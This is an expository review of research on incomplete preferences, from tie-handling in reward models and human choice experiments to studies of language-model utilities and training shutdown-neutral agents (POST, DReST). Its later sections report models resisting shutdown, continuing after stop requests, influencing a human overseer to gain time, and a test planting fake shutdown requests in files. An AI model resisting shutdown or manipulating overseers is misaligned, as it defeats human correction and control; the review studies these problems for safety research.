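Forced choices produce more usable data, because many training methods cannot use ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a project that compared answers to legal questions by a fixed list of criteria and discarded every tie, leaving only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Judges who can call ties also differ in how readily they do so. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, individual tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7 per cent, and the judges who called more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that frequent ties hide real differences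 in quality. If so, some judges call ties to avoid difficult comparisons.

Another argument is that the language model must choose a reply even when the judge hesitates. Even an inconsistent judge can provide useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a judge who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They object to treating a judge's answers the same way when she has no preference, or when something irrelevant, such as the order of the replies, determines her choice.

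Their evidence suggests that such answers don't simply cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent judges from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that a developer's treatment of inconsistent judges can change what a model learns, though not which verdicts were right. A model must always reply, but it need not give everyone the same reply. If developers knew that their users were divided between A and B, they could have the model ask what kind of advice a user wanted.

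### Training on ties

Developers can keep ties if they change the formula. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds two older statistical models into DPO. One of them, by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper, gives a win the probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + ν e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

and assigns whatever probability remains after both possible wins to a tie. When ν is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When ν is 5, replies with equal scores tie 67 per cent of the time, and a reply with a lead of 4 wins 92 per cent of the time and ties 8 per cent.

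*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses this kind of training for a reward model that judges generated videos, with data on wins, losses and ties and a tie parameter of 5. It does so because a plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos clearly different scores. Training on ties brings those scores closer together and keeps large differences for decisive wins. Human-labelled ties have been scarce, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists this among its limitations.

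Pulling scores together is the right response to indifference but not to a gap. Suppose judges now record ties because they can't compare B with either A or A+, while A+ still beats A 90 per cent of the time. With ν at 5, the scores of A+ and A must be 3.8 apart to produce that win rate, so B can't be close to both. Even if B is halfway between them, the model predicts that A+ beats B 57 per cent of the time.

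Benavoli and colleagues represent the gap by learning two utility functions instead of one. In their data, a person may return both options, meaning each is better on one of the functions. From 100 simulated choices among 60 options, their program recovered the shape of both functions, up to relabellings that preserve order. They use a separate model for a person with a single utility function who returns both options because she can't tell them apart. Because two functions are harder to estimate than one, Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot that learns this way to be less certain of what people want and to consult them more often.

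## What experiments find in people and in language models

Danan (2005) says in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an experimenter who assumes people's preferences are complete can read them directly from their choices. But people forced to choose between two options may pick one even when they can't compare them. Experimenters looking for such gaps in people's preferences have therefore offered a third option, such as waiting. Most tests of language models still force a choice.

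### Paying to postpone a decision

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked people to choose between lotteries and sure sums of money, but let them postpone the decision to a later session for a small fee. For example, someone might choose between £8 for certain and an even chance of £20 or nothing. If she prefers one option, she has no reason to pay for a delay. The same is true if she is indifferent, since she would be equally happy to take either now. But people did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They also found that people were still generally risk-averse after allowing for incomplete preferences.

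This conclusion depends on why people wait. Suppose a woman values the lottery at £8 today but expects to value it at either £6 or £10 by the next session, with equal probability. If she waits, she will take the sure £8 in the first case and the lottery in the second, for an average value of £9. She should therefore pay up to £1 to wait, even though she can rank the two options on both days. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. A postponed choice shows a gap in someone's preferences only if this motive has been ruled out.

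The test can also miss gaps. Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, would gain nothing from an extra week to decide if he expected to be just as torn at the end.

### Bets with unknown odds

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl looked for the gaps in preference that Bewley described, which come from uncertain beliefs. They designed choices for which some patterns of answers fit Bewley's theory but not theories that assume complete preferences.

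Theories of complete and incomplete preferences can make different predictions when a person compares a bet on a flood with lotteries at known odds, as in Karni and Vierø's measure of incomplete beliefs. If her preferences are complete and she always prefers better odds, she is indifferent between the bet and the lottery at one probability at most, so indifference can't explain why she might be undecided at 40, 50 and 60 per cent.

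About half of the subjects behaved as a version of Bewley's theory predicts. Cettolin and Riedl report that three other explanations do not account for the pattern: that people treat stated probabilities as higher or lower than they are, that they make mistakes, and that their indifference is intransitive. Ruling out intransitive indifference matters most, because people who can't notice small differences also seem to have gaps in their preferences when given the sweetening test. When the experimenters varied the prize on the uncertain bet, the pattern persisted and choices changed as the theory predicts.

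This is the best evidence here that gaps are common, but "half" is a share of people, not of choices. The tasks were also designed to elicit such gaps, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people meet them in ordinary life.

### Measuring a range

Some experimenters try to measure the size of a gap in a person's preferences. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) models people who start with incomplete preferences and try to complete them. The model leads to a payment scheme that gives people a reason to report their indecision truthfully, and an experiment supported the model.

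Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design in which people are given lists of choices between lotteries and can defer some of the choices. A person's deferred choices give a range for the value of a lottery, and a set of utility functions may be able to represent that range.

Repeating a question is simpler but reveals less, since people may change their answers out of indifference or by mistake. According to Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), many experiments have found that people change their answers when they face the same risky choice again, and researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

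### One utility function for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. The newest models they list, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, date from 2024.

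They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. It follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The fitted function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive, meaning they chose the same outcome more consistently when the researchers repeated or reordered a question. Their choices also formed fewer cycles. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers.

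Mazeika and colleagues also tested the numerical scale. They offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. These values were closer for more capable models. They could have disagreed, because the fitted distances come from how consistently a model chooses, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's distances come from preferences among gambles. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

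### Why a decisive model may still have gaps

Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness "one proxy" for completeness, but a model can have either without the other. A model that ranked all 500 outcomes equal would have complete preferences, yet it would split every pair evenly. A model with gaps in its preferences would be perfectly decisive if it settled every gap by picking the outcome with the shorter description, and the experimenters would never see the gaps. The low rate of cycles shows that the larger models did not decide at random, but they may still have had gaps, because a model that fills its gaps by a consistent rule also avoids cycles.

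Some answers depended only on the labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when its answer depended on the label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. They show that the utility function predicts choices better if they average the two orders, which turns these answers into even splits.

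Better prediction shows that an even split summarises such answers well, but not that the model is indifferent. If GPT-4o had a gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, it could have given the same answers at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. A sweetening test would offer $3,100 instead of $3,000. A model that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers $3,100 to $3,000, should take the $3,100 in both orders, whereas a model with a gap might still answer "A".

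The study's best-known results also assume no gaps. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such an exchange rate is the point at which the model is indifferent between the two. If the model had no preference between one Japanese life and any number of American lives from 3 to 30, the fitted curves would still produce a single rate. The answers could still show a bias against Americans, but the figure of ten would be much less meaningful.

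Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended more than smaller ones to rate such a future lower when the original preference was stronger. This fits Thornley's point that an agent has a reason to protect a strict preference but not a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that the models actively resist changes to their values.

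### Can one ranking explain the answers?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption that a model has one ranking and that its inconsistencies are noise. They gave four tasks to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, the models chose the city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and labelled the options with random letters.

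If a model has one score for each item and adds the same kind of random noise to every score, its choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. When A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the rate at which A beats C must be at least the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

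Some shortfall will appear by chance in any finite set of answers. To find out how much to expect, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate. They assumed only that an item's chance of beating another never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. The Bradley–Terry formula and many alternatives satisfy this assumption. They fitted a relationship of this kind, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the average shortfall in each set with the average shortfall in the real answers.

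The real shortfall was too large in nearly every combination of model and task. This held when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so differences in wording and order do not explain it. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

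Preferential gaps can cause such a failure, as with the clarinet replies, where A+ usually beat A but B won half of its comparisons with each.

But the test can also fail with a single utility function if the noise differs between items, as Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. Suppose A+, A and B have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 for A+ and A and 5 for B. A+ then beats A almost every time, but it beats B only 58 per cent of the time. So a failure does not rule out every model with a single utility function. Such a model still can't explain the choices of GPT-OSS 20B about the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in such a model the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

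### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from several rankings, each of them consistent. In their statistical model, every answer begins with a random draw of one ranking, and some rankings are more likely than others. With probability α, the answer is then a coin toss. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores θ of the chosen ranking. Under that ranking, the chance that item i beats item j is

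α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The coin toss is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

Suppose each choice follows one of two equally likely rankings, A+ ≻ A ≻ B or B ≻ A+ ≻ A. Without noise, A+ is always chosen over A, and B is chosen half the time against either, which is the pattern sought in the sweetening test. The two rankings also resemble a multi-utility representation. But the same mixture would describe a group of people with opposite views, or a model that imitates a different person each time. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, not that separate rankings exist inside them.

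The fit allows up to five rankings. To count them, the researchers calculate an effective number, which gives less weight to rare rankings. If the rankings have probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, it is

exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ)

Three equally likely rankings have an effective number of 3. The fit to human answers on the Moral Machine gave three rankings with shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which have an effective number of 2.6.

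| Model and year | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (2024) | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (2025) | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (2026) | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

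An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge reliably. The figures of 4.9 are also uncertain, because they are close to the maximum of five and the method was less accurate on artificial data with five rankings. They are better read as "many rankings" than as "about five".

The number of rankings found in a model doesn't measure how many sets of values it has. City populations have a correct order, so a second ranking of them can't be a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they interpret several rankings as plural values only in tasks that call for judgement. But their method finds extra rankings in the same way in both kinds of task, so it can't rule out that the moral rankings are a kind of confusion too.

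A model with a count of 1.0 can still be inconsistent. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on the Moral Machine but fails the test of strong stochastic transitivity there, so a mixture of rankings does not explain its inconsistencies.

To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most with the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and cities, although the fitted mixture had about three or more rankings there for some models.

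The human rankings are easier to interpret because they come from many people. Differences between them show that people disagree, not that any one person's preferences have a gap. The most common ranking spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, while the next most common spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's ranking is similar to the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two rankings match neither.

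### Reasoning about someone else's gaps

Whether an agent has gaps in its own preferences is separate from whether it can recognise gaps in someone else's. Someone who would choose law over the clarinet without hesitation can still understand that Bob has not ranked x against y. The studies by Mazeika and Chawla concern the models' own choices. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether models notice when another agent's stated preferences don't determine the answer to a question. It covers four models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

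In one task, the model was given an agent's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the agent would prefer. Suppose a person likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tiramisu. She would prefer pizza with sushi to burgers with tiramisu, because she likes both items in the first bundle more than either item in the second. But her ranking does not determine whether she prefers pizza with tiramisu or sushi with burgers, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite dish.

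Across three types of ranking, the models reported that the question was open in at most 20 per cent of cases, and often in none. In at least 80 per cent of cases they followed a lexicographic rule, which picks the bundle with the best single item. They did so even when it meant choosing one highly ranked item over more than 20 lower-ranked ones. When the ranking did determine the answer, they were nearly always right, so they had understood the task.

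Hosseini and colleagues checked whether their scoring was too strict by also accepting answers that stated the lexicographic rule as an assumption. No model then scored above 23 per cent. Writing the rankings as ordinary sentences about food did not help the two models tested this way. When a question concerned an item missing from the ranking, GPT-5.2 identified the problem about half the time, but in the same test it never identified two bundles of ranked items as incomparable.

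Another task stated a partial order directly, as a list of comparisons such as "a is preferred to b". The model had to work out whether a chain of comparisons connected two items. The table shows the results for 100 items and 150 comparisons, where the questions that the comparisons settled required a chain of length nine. The multiple-choice version included an option for not having enough information to decide.

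| Model | Open questions: free answer | Open questions: multiple choice | Settled questions: free answer | Settled questions: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS missed most of the long chains, so they often reported a gap where there was none. With chains of length three, both were always right. Their results on the open questions alone make them seem better at recognising gaps than they are. Claude found every chain, but when there was none, it usually chose the item that did better against the other items in the list instead of reporting a gap.

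When offered the option "not enough information", every model answered all the open questions correctly, but Claude also chose it for most of the settled questions. Only Gemini improved without doing worse on the settled ones. A developer who tested the option only on open questions would conclude that it had solved the problem.

Letting the models write and run programs removed their errors on long rankings with a definite answer, but they got every question about incomparable bundles wrong because they wrote the lexicographic rule into the program. An assistant that shops or plans for someone in this way would fill the gaps in that person's preferences with a rule the person never stated.

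These failures do not show whether the models have gaps of their own. Hosseini and colleagues cite a study of who should receive a donated kidney, *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), as evidence that models don't reproduce the indecision people express over hard moral choices. That may mean the models have fewer gaps than people, or only that they report them less often.

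## Building agents with gaps on purpose

An AI agent with a complete ranking of outcomes usually has a preference about when people switch it off. If it expects to achieve more by running for longer, it has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it expects to achieve less, it has a reason to hasten it. Thornley, who defended preferential gaps against money pumps, wants developers to train agents that have no preference about the timing. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls the target condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the history of a run up to the moment of shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

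In a training prompt from the June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a follow-up study, an AI model has to write a policy memo that will be scored out of 10. The memo can score 7 or 6 if the model stops at the usual time, and 10 or 8 if it asks for more time. A model that satisfies POST prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but it has no preference between either outcome at the usual time and either outcome with more time.

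A model that was indifferent between short and long histories could still have a reason to delay shutdown. For example, it might be indifferent between a short history scoring 7 and a long one scoring 8. Since it would prefer a long history scoring 10 to the long one scoring 8, transitivity would make it prefer the long history scoring 10 to the short one as well. A designer could instead make it indifferent between the short history and the long one scoring 10, but it would then prefer any better long history to the short one. A gap can remain after such improvements, as in the sweetening test, and POST requires it to remain after all of them.

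### Paying to change the odds

An agent rarely chooses directly how long it will run before being shut down. Instead, its actions change the probabilities of an early or late shutdown. In another prompt from the follow-up study, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its effort on making a late shutdown more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
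|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its average score gives up a point to change how likely shutdown is at each time. A model that cares only about its score at each length doesn't, because its speech would be one point worse whenever the shutdown came. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent satisfying POST wouldn't either. Giving up the point would be like agreeing to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then spending money to bias the coin.

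Their proof that such an agent never resists shutdown needs several further assumptions:

- The agent obeys Negative Dominance, Lederman's principle about lotteries with unranked prizes.
- Its preferences contain no cycles.
- If it had a preference between any two lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths, it would also prefer a lottery that almost always gives a better result and never gives a worse one.
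- If it has no preference between two lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them.
- It never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of complying that leaves the same lengths possible, gives a better result at one of them and is at least as good at the others.

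Negative Dominance is open to doubt because it conflicts with independence for some agents with gaps. The proof also relies on the last assumption, so it does not cover an agent that can avoid shutdown without doing its work less well. Thornley and colleagues describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which also covers actions that improve the result at one length and worsen it at another. The agent adds up its expected utilities at each possible length without weighting them by how probable that length is. If the scores are utilities, leaving the chances alone is worth 4 + 9 = 13 and paying is worth 3 + 8 = 11. The agent behaves roughly as if it were certain it could not affect its chances of shutdown.

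### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It works as follows:

1. The agent goes through the same environment many times, without being able to tell one round from another.
2. In each round, the program divides the value of what the agent collects, c, by the most it could have collected in a history of that length, m. A longer history therefore earns no more just because it offers more.
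3. The program multiplies the result by a factor that is smaller if the agent has already chosen that length often. The reward in round i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, and k is the number of lengths available.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. It receives 1 in the first round. In the second, it receives 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it changes. Always choosing the same length therefore yields 1.95 over two rounds. Alternating would yield 2.05, but the agent has no information about which round it is in, so it does best by choosing each length half the time, which yields 2.00 on average.

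Two measures show how well the training works. Usefulness is the share of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it chooses:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l, C is the value it collects, and the maximum is over all policies. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

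With two lengths, an even split scores 1 for Neutrality, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward over two or more rounds also maximises Usefulness and Neutrality.

### From gridworlds to language models

The first experiments used simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and collected a coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and collected a coin worth 2 when they didn't press it.

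In the first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of grids. The June version added two larger language models and everyday tasks such as writing memos. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the comparison agent first and the DReST agent second. For the two larger language models, the comparison agent is the same model before fine-tuning.

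| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.936, 0.900 | 0.199, 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667, 0.742 | 0.000, 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635, 0.742 | 0.000, 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 0.966 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.009, 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944, 1.000 | 0.709, 0.999 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on new grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

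Outside a gridworld, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the division by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### A gap or a trained habit?

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would choose at random. So an agent that randomises between lengths has no preference between them, whatever happens inside it. To show that this is a gap rather than a tie, they point out that DReST agents always choose a long history with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but choose at random between a short history with a coin worth 1 and either of the long ones. However, they trained a separate agent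 for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

The language models come closer to passing the test. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,000 prompts with varying coin values, and chose the best short history 564 times and the best long one 436 times. But the training rewarded this behaviour directly. A model that picked a length at random and then chose the best option of that length would give the same answers, without necessarily making anything like the judgement of a person torn between law and the clarinet.

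Choices unlike those in training are better evidence. When Llama-3.2-3B could gain time by influencing a human overseer, it did so in 91 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 47 per cent after DReST. With two options, a model that habitually chose at random would score close to 47 per cent. The follow-up study's test with prompts like the mayor's speech is more informative, because such a model would pay half the time.

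| | Qwen3-8B, before and after DReST | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62%, 30% | 42%, 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59%, 1% | 53%, 0% |

Both models ended well below 50 per cent, as Thornley's argument predicts. Qwen also changed the chances more often than not when this improved the score at every length, and did so about half the time when it made no difference to those scores. Llama remained unlikely to change the chances even when doing so improved the score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid such actions in general. Neither model fully meets the condition, since an agent that never accepts a lower score to change the chances would have a probability of zero.

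### What the neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores the benefits of a longer run. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long one a coin worth 4, the agent averages 3 instead of 4. If the long run offers 1,000, the agent averages 501 instead of 1,000, yet its Usefulness is still 1. This loss, which Thorstad calls a safety tax, has no upper limit.

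Cullen and colleagues had already conceded that their measure, Usefulness, differs from ordinary usefulness. They did not measure how many coins the agent collected, because an agent that maximised that number would prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown. Thornley answers that agents in the world will face lotteries over lengths, and can work effectively while treating their chances of shutdown as fixed. This reduces the loss of usefulness but does not remove it. In the mayor's case, the agent gives up half a point on average. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot might not make a detour to recharge. Developers could recover some of the loss by setting the length of each run themselves.

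Thorstad also questions whether the tax is necessary. An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to prefer the results of staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad objects that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found on a walk, but drop it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason to comply. But Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals and may not care what people want. They expect it to be easier to train than good goals, because developers can readily observe the length of a run, but they have not yet tested this.

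Current models sometimes carry on after a request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases on three sets of tasks, and sometimes gave finishing their work as the reason. When Biyani and colleagues removed the check and planted requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases. *ShutdownMod* did not test DReST, which rewards neutrality about length and does not teach a model whose requests to obey.

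### Helping a person who has gaps

Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to represent gaps in people's preferences. In their assistance game, a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person, who then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's only objective is to satisfy her preferences, which it must learn from the preferences she reports between possible actions.

Suppose the robot is considering a refund for a customer. It may assign a 60 per cent chance to the refund being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10, or it may be certain that the refund is worth 10.

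| | Average value if the robot is unsure | Value if the robot is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the refund | 2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never makes mistakes | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong 30% of the time | 3 | 7 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always remains under human supervision if the person is rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her utility, and even that may not be enough. For example, if she were wrong half the time, deferring would be worth only 1 to the unsure robot, so it would act alone.

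The guarantee for rational people fails when a person has competing utilities and has to choose anyway. Suppose the refund is worth 6 to her in customer satisfaction and −4 in money, doing nothing is worth 0 on both, and she has no exchange rate between the two, so she picks at random. A robot that averages the two utilities values the refund at 1 and treats half her choices as mistakes. Deferring is then worth only 0.5, so the robot issues the refund without consulting her.

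The repair gives the robot a vector of utilities instead of a single number. Giving the refund is now worth (6, −4), doing nothing (0, 0), and deferring (3, −2) on average. No option is at least as good as another on both measures, so deferring is no longer a mistake. But giving the refund without asking is not a mistake either, so in this example the repair permits the robot to consult her without requiring it to.

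All these results assume that the robot already has the right objective, so they offer no protection against the misaligned agents that concern Thornley.

Benavoli and colleagues propose handling shutdown with a strict priority instead of a gap. If a robot adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. They therefore make the value of shutting down depend on whether the person has asked for it, and rank obedience above any amount of success at the task. Like the hospital's strict priority for avoiding deaths, this ranking can be complete, but no single numerical scale represents it. They show that a robot with such a ranking would be useful and willing to shut down, but admit that the ranking is hard to learn from preference data. Telling a model about the priority may not be enough. In an experiment by Jeremy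 Schlatter and colleagues, described by Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2 per cent of the time after they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.
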